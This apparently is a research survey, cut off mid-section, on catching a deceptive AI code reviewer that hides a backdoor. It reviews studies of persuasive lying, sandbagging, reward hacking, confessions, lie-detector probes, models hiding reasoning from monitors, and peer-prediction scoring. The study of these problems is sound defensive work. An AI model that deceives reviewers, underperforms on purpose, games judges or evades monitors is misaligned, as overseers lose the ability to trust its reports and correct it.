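A reader who checks claims would be better off with the longer version. Checking three claims at random would expose at least one falsehood 76% of the time if 62% of the claims were accurate, and 53% of the time if 78% were. These models scattered their errors, but a model hiding one backdoor would surround a single lie with true claims.

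*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words, and that it helped to explain why some human persuaders did better than others. Newer models seem to make more claims without being asked. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot given the same instruction to persuade as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in those experiments. The newer model is the most likely explanation, but the two studies weren't a controlled comparison. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* also found that chatbots were less persuasive when people knew the chatbots were trying to persuade them.

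Danry and colleagues' preprint contains some evidence in the other direction. Each extra premise in a deceptive reason was associated with 0.13 points less belief in a false headline, and longer reasons were less effective at making people doubt true headlines. The researchers looked for these patterns only after the experiment, in a small set of short texts, so Hackenburg and colleagues' result deserves more weight. Still, when there are few enough claims to think about, a reader may treat an extra one as another thing to doubt.

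Conversation adds to the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and that talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The maintainer therefore has a reason to read the model's written review without discussing it with the model. She can ask a different reviewer any questions she has.

A report's style can also hide its errors. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed AI answers to more than 200 people, with explanations that varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. People trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary explanations. The most misleading explanations resembled an expert's, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. People were more vulnerable on harder tasks and on factual subjects such as medicine, and less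 vulnerable in mathematics and law. Code review may be closer to mathematics, but the maintainer may still be vulnerable because she asked for help with a task that was too hard for her.

### Reasons given and reasons held

A model's stated reasons may be unrelated to why it reached its verdict. The maintainer's model calls the patch clean to get it merged, and the four numbered claims are only the justification it gives her.

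Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers doesn't reliably solve this. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with an honest option and a deceptive one. In one, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's work, and the employee would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. The model wrote out its reasoning and then recommended an option. The researchers gave a second model the reasoning up to just before it revealed the decision and asked it to predict the recommendation.

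The second model identified about 97% of the reasoning that led to an honest recommendation, but only about 53% of the reasoning that led to a deceptive one. It read almost 1,000 words on average, and the first model was more than 90% confident in its recommendations. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons, and the choice to deceive could come unexpectedly at the end.

Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as no better than chance, but the predictions were still informative. The sample had equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases, so if the second model wrongly predicted deception in only 3% of the honest ones, about 95% of its warnings were correct. Its predictions of honesty were much less reliable, since about a third of the reasoning it judged honest ended in a recommendation to deceive. If only 1 recommendation in 100 were deceptive, about 15% of its warnings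 would be correct.

These models were advising someone else to deceive rather than lying to the person who asked. A model with a hidden aim might reveal less, because it could write its reasoning with its readers in mind.

Asking for reasoning may help even if nobody can interpret it. Yuan and colleagues found that models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first, and even more often when they reasoned for longer. Deceptive recommendations also changed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma or simply asked again. This is another reason for the maintainer to ask the same question in several ways. But the dilemmas gave the models no lasting reason to deceive, while a model determined to get a backdoor merged would have one every time she asked.

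She can still check claim 3, whatever the model's reason for making it. But the model's stated reasons are weak evidence about whether it is deceptive.

### Unwanted content in an honest report

A long report can also contain things nobody asked for, even if every statement in it is true. An accurate review of the patch might quote a private key from a configuration file, or dwell on the contributor's past mistakes until the maintainer stops trusting him.

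*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. There are many ways to prove the bridge is unsafe, so the debater can choose evidence that also points to poor maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge, but also picks up a belief about who is to blame that nobody has examined.

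Holland and colleagues show that rules about accuracy don't prevent this. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities and can shift each one slightly to hint at the answer to some other question. If the shifts are small enough, the opponent can't successfully object to any of them, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. The leaked information grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift. The proof covers only shifts smaller than 1/2,400, so hinting at a single yes or no would take on the order of a million rounds or more. In ordinary writing, choosing which true facts to mention is a much quicker way to hint at an answer.

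One proposed countermeasure lets the opponent object to a series of small shifts in the same direction. A longer series exposes smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. The guarantee covers only this way of leaking information, so it doesn't make the transcript safe in general.

### Letting someone else read the report

The maintainer could use a detailed report without reading it. The model would write its full review, a program or a separate judge would read it, and she would receive only a fixed-form result, such as "merge" or "reject", or a whole number from 0 to 100. A result chosen from so few options can't contain an argument or a leaked key.

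Hiding the reasons from someone who sees only the verdict wouldn't protect her much if the verdict stayed the same. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, the wrong label alone had about three-quarters of the effect that the label and reason had together on belief in false headlines, and about 80% for true ones. Hiding the reasons therefore helps mainly when the person who reads the full report catches the lie and changes the verdict.

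A program is the safest reader because nobody can persuade it. It could search for the constant from line 212 and return "reject" if the constant was there, whatever the review said. But a program can only run the checks that somebody thought to write, so a person or a model is needed to understand any new checks that a review suggests.

#### Judges that plausible reasons can fool

Plausible explanations can mislead models too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. Each judged the same wrong answers with and without a plausible explanation. The explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. When given an explanation, the models accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

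Suppose the maintainer's judge sees only the verdict and the code, and rejects 80 of every 100 false "clean" verdicts. If adding the review lowers that rate by 13 points, 33 backdoored patches get through instead of 20. Overall accuracy would be a poor way to spot the problem. It fell by less than two points in the experiment, presumably because the explanations also made the judges accept more correct answers.

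The wording of the question put to a judge can greatly affect its ratings. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies explanations of why a system refused a request. If the system refused for two reasons and the explanation mentions only one, that reason is correct, but fixing that problem alone won't get the request approved. Three judges rated explanations of such refusals from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were true, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. The table shows how well each judge's ratings picked out the explanations that would work if someone acted on them, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

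| Judge | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The first question was not about the outcome, so low scores there are partly to be expected. But the ratings were also little better than chance at identifying faithful explanations, scoring 0.54 to 0.56. The maintainer should therefore ask her judge what would happen, for example whether the released program would let someone log in with the constant as a password, rather than whether the review seems correct. She also needs an exact check on some cases, because without one the researchers could not have known that GPT-6 Luna predicted outcomes well and Qwen3.8-27B did not.

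#### What the judge takes on

The judge now faces most of the risks the maintainer faced. A persuasive review can mislead it, and anything unwanted in the report reaches it instead of her. If it is a copy of the reviewer, it may also act to get the backdoor merged. Holland and colleagues mention two possible defences, restricting access to the transcript and changing how precise the reports are, but say each needs its own analysis.

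But a judge is easier to test than a person. The maintainer can show it hundreds of reviews of patches she already understands, including some with false verdicts, and present each verdict both with and without the reasons. If it accepts more false verdicts when it sees the reasons, she can have it answer first, as EleutherAI's judge did, and then use the review only to choose which facts to check.

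She also loses the chance to notice a mistake in the review herself, because a bare "merge" from the judge gives her as little to check as a bare yes from the original model. She can make up for this by storing the full reports and having an auditor who has no say in merging check a random sample of the reports on approved changes.

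## Asking a model about its own honesty

The maintainer can also ask the model about its own conduct. After it tells her that the patch is clean, she could ask "Did you lie?" and accept a yes or no, or ask for a full account of what it was supposed to do and where it fell short. A model that has lied has a reason to lie again, but researchers have found partial ways around this, such as reading the model's internal activity while it answers or rewarding it for confessing.

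### A spoken "no" and the activity behind it

Cooney and colleagues put the question "Did you lie?" to 13 models they had trained to hide something. To build one, they gave a model an instruction, such as to use the fact that the user is female but deny knowing it. They had another model lightly edit its answers, then trained the original model on the edited answers without the instruction. Other models invented academic citations or deliberately did badly on maths questions asked in English.

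These models discussed their secrets in their written reasoning and then denied them to the user, which is good evidence that they were lying. Cooney and colleagues also gave some of them tasks unlike the training examples. For example, a model translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French has to decide whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% or 78% of such cases, depending on the base model. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

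The models' denials were no help because the models had been trained to deny their secrets. Cooney and colleagues therefore built a "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads a model's internal activity as it answers yes or no. They trained it on questions about which country a famous city is in, after telling models to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. An honest model and one that denies its lie both answer "no" to "Did you lie?", so the probe had to tell them apart by their internal activity.

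The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | What it reads | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe | internal activity at the yes or no | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary deception probe | internal activity during the original reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | probabilities of yes and no on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

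The Did-You-Lie probe kept only a little of its accuracy on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. At that score, if it cleared 99% of honest answers, it would catch 31% of lies. It scored 0.85 when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, so the training, rather than the subject of the lie, seems to have weakened the signal. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which the maintainer won't have if she uses the model through a company's website.

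A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the models' written reasoning as well as their replies and did best on trained lies, at 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had verified each model's hidden beliefs by checking that the model's reasoning revealed them. A model whose reasoning didn't reveal its hidden beliefs would be harder to catch this way.

A model's confession can also be false. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, it confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models confessed on at most 2.5%. Llama also said it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". If the maintainer's reviewer confesses to lying, the maintainer should ask it which line contains the backdoor before believing it.

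### Judging the answer as someone else's

A model may be more willing to call an answer false if it doesn't have to admit that the answer was its own. The simplest way to use this is to show the model its own statement and ask whether the statement is truthful. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, a research newsletter, reports that Anthropic tested this self-classification on 32 models that lied in different ways. Self-classification scored 0.82 on the measure used earlier for EleutherAI's judge, the chance that a random lie looks more suspicious than a random honest answer. The best method Anthropic found used a model with extra honesty training as the classifier and scored 0.88. More elaborate techniques, including probes, did worse.

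Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, studied how the wording of the question matters. They collected about 200,000 honest and dishonest answers from eight families of open models, using situations that pressured the models to lie. In one, they told a model playing chess that they would delete it if its rating rose above 1,200, and it chose a worse move than it could have found. They asked models about the answers in the first person ("Did you lie?") and in the third person ("Did the AI in this conversation lie?"), with and without a detailed definition of lying.

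Qwen3-235B, a large model, scored 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B scored from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording, and smaller models were close to chance. Models of every size did better in the third person. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, and that it can judge somebody else without doing so. But the third-person version also let the model explain itself and give a score from 1 to 100, while the plain first-person version allowed only a single letter, so some of the improvement may have come from the format.

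Most of these lies came from situations that researchers had constructed. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used lies that already existed. Chinese developers train their models not to discuss certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often made false claims about these subjects but sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. They had each model check its own replies in two ways. In one, they presented the reply as another model's work. In the other, they followed up in the same conversation by asking whether the model had just said anything inaccurate or biased.

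When the reply appeared to be another model's, both models judged it almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship. The follow-up question detected false replies from the larger model, but with more false alarms. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful replies than after false ones.

The researchers left out replies that were partly true and partly false, which made the task easier. The result may also depend on what the developers trained the models to do, since training a model to give an approved answer about Tiananmen Square doesn't necessarily train it to defend that answer when marking someone else's work. If the maintainer pastes the review into a new conversation and asks whether the reviewer was lying, she might catch a model with a similarly narrow habit of lying. But a model that lied in the review to get the backdoor merged would have the same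 reason to lie when marking it.

### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma models to better answer the question "Did you lie?", with about 5,000 examples at a time, using half of their categories of lie and keeping the rest for testing. Scores on the categories used in training rose from 0.60 to 0.95. Scores on the other categories stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than without training, and larger models with no special training often did better.

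The trained detectors seem to have learned to recognize particular kinds of lies. Training on cases where a model denied being able to produce text art helped them detect deliberately bad chess, perhaps because both involve pretending to be incapable. Training on factual lies didn't help them detect lies a model told while playing a role. Most detectors that had not trained on sandbagging could hardly detect it. A detector trained on lies about test scores or company scandals might therefore miss a lie about line 212.

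Sometimes a model may be unable to detect that it has done anything wrong. In one test, Hopkins and colleagues showed models several questions in which a star marked the right answer, then one in which it marked a wrong answer. Some models picked the starred answer and justified it with a plausible argument that never mentioned the star. The researchers counted this as a lie about the model's reasoning, but the part of the model that wrote the explanation may have had no information about why the model chose that answer. In that case, even an honest model would not confess. Deciding what counted as a lie was difficult in general, and about 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

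### Confessions

A structured account asks for much more than a yes or no. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers describe training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, after its main answer. The report has three parts, shown here with the patch as an example:

1. A list of everything the answer should have done, including goals that nobody stated. One goal would be to report any way of logging in without the right password.
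2. An analysis of whether the answer met each goal. An honest analysis would admit that the review had passed off a master password as a test value.
3. A list of uncertainties and difficult judgement calls, such as whether a function that the reviewer couldn't run behaves as its comments describe.

During training, a separate judge scores the confession for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. So if a model cheats and then admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for the admission.

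The confession judge can make mistakes, so the model could try to fool it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect honesty to earn more reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model gets more reward on average by using the trick. If denying the trick also has a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge, admitting it earns more whenever the judge is more than 50% likely to accept the admission. Getting the admission accepted should usually be easy, because the model can point to the trick.

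An experiment with a weak judge supports this. OpenAI asked a model to write text in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet the model confessed increasingly often until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

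Across a range of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The model would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the cases, but to 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. The maintainer therefore can't work out from the 4.4% figure alone how likely a guilty reviewer is to confess.

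#### What the training changed

Barak and colleagues later compared the model's confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to report this as a failure to meet a goal, where before it might have said only that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already rarely confessed to things it hadn't done.

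On one test, the model's confessions seemed to get worse after training. The researchers told the model that they would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. After training, it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid passing the threshold. Such a confession would still help the maintainer, who needs to know that claim 3 is false more than why the model made it. But an auditor trying to learn whether the model has a hidden aim would most need the reason for the wrong answers, which the confession leaves out.

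Barak and colleagues also tried giving confessions to monitors, models that look for misbehaviour. In many cases, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the original reasoning, though sometimes the confession helped. The tests weren't ideal for confessions, because many measured whether a hint had influenced the model rather than whether the model had done something wrong. Confessions still work when a model writes no reasoning. But because they follow a fixed form, a model might answer every question on it honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

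#### When denial is the easier option

OpenAI found that nearly all the missing confessions came from ambiguous instructions, mistakes the model hadn't noticed, or other confusion. This is encouraging about GPT-5 Thinking, but it means the tests contained few, if any, cases of a model trying to hide its misconduct when asked to confess. They therefore provide little evidence about how the method would work on a model that does this.

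*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that honesty may be the easiest option today but won't stay that way for long. An admission is easy to verify because it points to something specific, but a claim that nothing is wrong is as hard to verify as the original answer. According to the reply, confession training can get the truth out of models that are bad at predicting which lies will succeed. A model that knew which backdoors the judge would miss could deny those, confess to the rest, and get full reward for both.

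OpenAI promises the model that nothing in a confession will count against it during training, but the maintainer will reject the patch if the model confesses. A model that pursues only training reward loses nothing by confessing, but a model whose goal is to get the backdoor merged would fail at that goal.

OpenAI describes confessions as a proof of concept, which it tested with little computing power and data. It also notes that they reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

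### Training a model to admit mistakes

Confession training rewards the model for its reports, while self-report fine-tuning gives it examples of the behaviour to copy. In *Spilling the Beans* (summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on just 770 examples of admitting factual errors in simple questions and answers. They then questioned it about hidden objectives it was pursuing in much more complex tasks.

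The training carried over to questions about hidden objectives. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well the model's answers revealed whether it had one. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's admissions that were correct and *R* is the share of real hidden objectives that it admitted. It rose from 0 to 0.98. The model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective across four tasks, compared with none before the training. It still pursued the objective after the training.

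A score of 0 means that the untrained model never correctly admitted to a hidden objective, so the experiment tests concealment better than one in which the model would have confessed anyway. It still differs from the maintainer's case, because the model had no long-standing aim of its own to protect and had not been trained to resist questioning. The researchers did give it decoy objectives to confess to, and the method still worked in three of four tasks. At the low end of the range, a model that revealed 28% of the details might admit that it wanted the patch merged without mentioning line 212.

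Other studies have found that general honesty training carries over to unrelated lies, though never completely. Anthropic's honesty training raised the average honesty of its dishonest models from 27% to 52%, or to 65% with suitable prompts. Casademunt and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the model got it right more often than it contradicted it. The smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% afterwards, although the training never mentioned the censored subjects. Training on ordinary chat data also helped, so some of the improvement may come from weakening the censorship rather than teaching honesty. A developer might weaken a shallow habit of hiding backdoors in the same way. It is unknown whether this would work on a model that understood the purpose of the training and tried to resist it.

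### One question or a full account

None of these studies asked a model about the same lies in both formats, a yes-or-no answer and a full account of its conduct. They used different models, lies and measures, so comparing their scores wouldn't settle which format is better. Hopkins and colleagues came closest by testing single-letter and longer answers about the same lies. But the longer answers explained a verdict on whether somebody had lied, and didn't list what the model was supposed to do and whether it had done it.

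A fair comparison could use models like those Cooney and colleagues trained, with secrets that the researchers had already verified. Researchers would ask for each format in separate conversations, set both to the same false alarm rate on honest answers, and count how many lies each exposed. They would also have to allow equal time for reasoning, since a model that writes a long account has more chance to think about its answer.

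Until someone does this, the main argument for a full account is that an admission may contain something to check. "The constant on line 212 works as a password" takes a few minutes to confirm, while a bare "yes, I lied" leaves the maintainer to search 400 lines. A detailed denial, such as a page listing the goals the review supposedly met, is no better evidence than "no", and it could reassure her more. She could ask for a yes or no first and request details only if the answer is yes, but after a no she would miss any problem the model would have mentioned under uncertainties.

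### Punishing what a model admits

OpenAI doesn't punish confessions, because a model can avoid punishment either by behaving better or by admitting less. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning creates the same problem. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* mentions earlier work in which training models directly against a monitor of their reasoning could lead them to disguise that reasoning. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking just as many without mentioning them. Someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which has happened.

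Penalising only a model's output may still make cheating harder to detect in its reasoning. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, another study in the November 2025 newsletter, researchers gave a model a task that it could complete only by cheating, and penalised it for mentioning in its output that it had read the code that checked its work. The model also began to mention this less often in its reasoning, and the share of cheating that a monitor detected there fell from about 80% to 10%. The model still completed the task more than 95% of the time, so it was still cheating.

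The researchers give two reasons. The first is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a change to one tends to affect the other. The second is that innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking output, so training reinforces both. In a different task, the detection rate stayed at about 40% when separate models produced the reasoning and the output and the training signal was kept away from the reasoning. Under standard training, the rate was 5%.

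Confessions might suffer from the same problem. OpenAI rewards the answer and the confession separately, but the same model writes both. Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the model may be able to draw on the reasoning behind its answer when it writes the confession. But if training teaches the model to hide shortcuts in its answers, it could start hiding them in its confessions too. The experiment with the weak judge is evidence against this, but only for one simple kind of cheating.

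#### Training against a lie detector

A developer could instead use a detector to find lies and penalise them. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines this approach with detectors that read a model's internal activity. Suppose an undetected lie scores 1 point, an honest answer scores 0 and a detected lie loses 1. If the detector catches 68% of lies, a lie loses 0.36 points on average, so an honest answer scores better than the average lie. But the detector's misses aren't random, and a model that finds a kind of lie the detector always misses will score 1 point every time.

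How often the model deceives depends heavily on how far training lets it change. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting from its starting version, a method called KL regularisation. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a post about the study, reports that with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, deception rates were up to 95% when this penalty was weak and as low as 25% when it was strong. With almost no penalty, some models wrote repetitive, formulaic answers that contained just enough to get a lie past the detector.

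FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), lists two other conditions that helped, a detector that catches a large share of lies and a training method in which the model learns from existing answers instead of generating its own. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model makes sense only if that model is mostly honest. If someone had already tampered with the maintainer's model, the same penalty would help preserve its hidden aim.

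An auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying should keep at least one detector out of training. Once developers have trained a model against a detector, a clean result may mean either that the model has become honest or that it has learned to lie in ways the detector misses.

#### Control over visible reasoning

A model may also be able to keep things out of its reasoning without any such training. Cooney and colleagues didn't tell the lying models to hide anything from the detector that reads reasoning when they tested it on instructed lies. They warn that this kind of monitoring may get harder as models become more capable, particularly if they get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model that could solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning would also reveal less to a monitor.

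A model that can hide something won't necessarily do so, but a model with a hidden aim would have a reason to. Cooney and colleagues' most accurate detector of trained lies relied on reasoning in which the models openly discussed their secrets. If a reviewer could keep line 212 out of its reasoning, that detector would have little evidence to use.

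## Scoring a model against other models

The maintainer can also give the same patch to several reviewers and score each one by how its answer relates to the others' answers. Economists developed this method, called peer prediction, for questions whose true answers may never be known, so it suits backdoors that can stay hidden for years.

### Rewarding more than agreement

The obvious scheme, rewarding a reviewer whenever its answer matches another reviewer's, can discourage honest answers. If reviewers call only 10% of patches unsafe, one that notices a problem may expect most of the others to have missed it, and would then score higher by answering "safe". Goel (2023) explains in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* that when a scheme rewards plain agreement, the best strategies are uninformative, such as everyone always giving the same answer.

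The Peer Truth Serum awards more points for matching on a rare answer. It compares a reviewer's answer with that of another reviewer picked at random, and if the two match, it awards 1 divided by the share of similar patches that received that answer. If 10% of similar patches were called "unsafe" and 90% "safe", a match on "unsafe" earns 1/0.1 = 10 points and a match on "safe" earns 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A reviewer that has spotted a problem and estimates a 40% chance that the other will answer "unsafe" can expect 4 points for answering "unsafe" and 0.67 for "safe". A reviewer that has found nothing might put that chance at 7%, so it can expect 0.7 points for "unsafe" and 1.03 for "safe", and the honest answer again has the higher expected score.

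Goel applied the same correction to the probabilities inside a single language model. Asked which Dutch city is the seat of government, a model may favour Amsterdam because it is a likely answer to almost any question about Dutch cities. Dividing each answer's probability by the probability the model gives it after a bare question mark raises the right answer, The Hague, relative to Amsterdam. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, this improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points for GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models, which are old and whose errors were mistakes rather than lies.

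### The Bayesian truth serum

The Peer Truth Serum needs a record of answers about similar patches. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks for a second report instead. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will give each answer. The score has two parts:

information score = ln(actual share giving this answer / predicted share)

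prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(this respondent's predicted share / actual share)

The predicted share in the first formula is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 40% of reviewers call a patch unsafe and all reviewers predicted that 25% would, each "unsafe" answer gets an information score of ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. Each "safe" answer gets ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22, even though most reviewers gave that answer.

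The prediction score is the logarithmic score with a constant subtracted, so that a perfect prediction gets 0. Here everyone gets 0.4 × ln(0.25/0.40) + 0.6 × ln(0.75/0.60), or about −0.05. The totals are 0.42 for "unsafe" and −0.28 for "safe". When the two parts have equal weight, as here, the group's scores always add up to zero.

#### Why honesty is an equilibrium

Honesty is an equilibrium under this score, meaning that no respondent can gain by lying while the others are honest. This is because a respondent's own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is.

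Suppose that half of the patches under review have a backdoor. Of the reviewers who look at a backdoored patch, 40% notice something wrong, compared with 10% for a clean patch. A reviewer that notices something concludes that a backdoor is 80% likely, so it predicts that 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of reviewers will say "unsafe". One that notices nothing thinks a backdoor is 40% likely and predicts 22%. The first reviewer therefore expects "unsafe" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. With a large group of otherwise honest reviewers, the expected information scores are:

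| What the reviewer noticed | If it says "unsafe" | If it says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Something wrong | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Nothing wrong | −0.33 | 0.02 |

The prediction score doesn't affect this choice, because one answer hardly changes the shares in a large group.

The proof assumes many respondents, and the number needed depends on their prior beliefs, which the scorer doesn't know. They must all have the same prior beliefs, as these reviewers do by agreeing on the 40% and 10% figures. What one reviewer notices must also be independent of what another notices, given whether the patch has a backdoor. The respondents must care only about their scores. Even then, the score rewards them for reporting what they believe, so if they all miss a backdoor, their honest answer is "safe".

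### Training a model on the score

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to reduce a model's sycophancy, its tendency to adopt whatever view the user states. For each true/false question, they sampled 64 answers, each with a prediction, from SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. They scored the answers as if each came from a different respondent, then trained the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, without supplying any correct answers.

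On 100 test questions, the share of answers that flipped when the user stated a view fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. When the model was rewarded for correct answers instead, flips fell by about the same amount.

Mytsyk and colleagues also tested parts of the score and other mechanisms. The table shows the change in flips when the test required only an answer.

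| Reward used in training | Change in flips (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 |
| Information score only | +24 |
| Prediction score only | −14 |
| Peer Truth Serum, with no predictions | −15 |

Dropping the prediction score removed the benefit because nothing rewarded accurate predictions anymore. If all 64 answers are "true" and all 64 predictions put the share of "true" answers at only 1%, each answer scores ln(1/0.01) = 4.6. In the experiment, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question and was right about half the time.

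It is harder to explain why the prediction score worked nearly as well on its own, since it doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues raise the possibility that the prompt itself discouraged agreement by telling the model that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward.

The predictions supply a baseline for how common each answer should be, but the Peer Truth Serum gets its baseline from past answers and did about as well. Two versions of a third mechanism asked for predictions but gave no bonus for rare answers, and neither significantly reduced flips. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bonus matters most, though they note that the scores from those two versions were also much noisier. If the maintainer has a good record of past reviews for similar patches, she may not need the predictions.

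The researchers ran each version only once. On the same test, flips hardly changed for three of the five models they tried. Their method also used about 80 times as much computing power as training on examples with correct answers. Sycophancy also differs from a hidden aim. The sampled answers disagreed because the model was sometimes honest and sometimes gave in to the user, so training had honest answers to reinforce. A reviewer that wanted a backdoor merged might tell the same lie in all 64 answers.

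### A small model as the scorekeeper

Two written reviews rarely match word for word, so nobody can count how many reviewers gave the same one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model, which they call the expert, to measure how well one answer predicts another. For each pair of respondents:

1. The expert estimates the probability of the second respondent's answer.
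2. It reads the first respondent's answer and estimates that probability again.
3. The first respondent earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

A respondent's total score comes from all such pairs, and from every expert if there are several. For example, if reading one review raises the probability of a sentence in another from 2% to 5%, the first review scores ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.92 for that sentence. If the probability falls to 1% instead, the first review loses 0.69. A review that reports a password on line 212 makes other honest reviews easier to predict, while one that denies the password is there makes them harder. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium here too, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score, as long as everyone shares prior beliefs.

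In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert used for scoring had only 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Accuracy recovered less when they replaced the scores with direct judgements from a 7-billion-parameter model.

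The method also resisted deception better as the gap in size grew. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who hears from an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, but a weak juror relies on the informant, so an honest informant helps a lot, a lying one does a lot of harm, and their scores differ more. The trend also held for models from different families, and for a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people.

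The scores are unreliable for any single answer. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models they paired. Some of the best results came from experts larger than the models they scored and others from much smaller experts, so a bigger gap doesn't always help. If the honest copy has a 70% chance of scoring higher on each question, and the questions are independent, it will score higher on more than half of 20 questions about 95% of the time. Comparing scores over many questions would therefore expose a reviewer that lies about everything, but not one that lies about a single patch.

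The correlation between scores and accuracy across groups of questions also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### Choosing an answer from the votes

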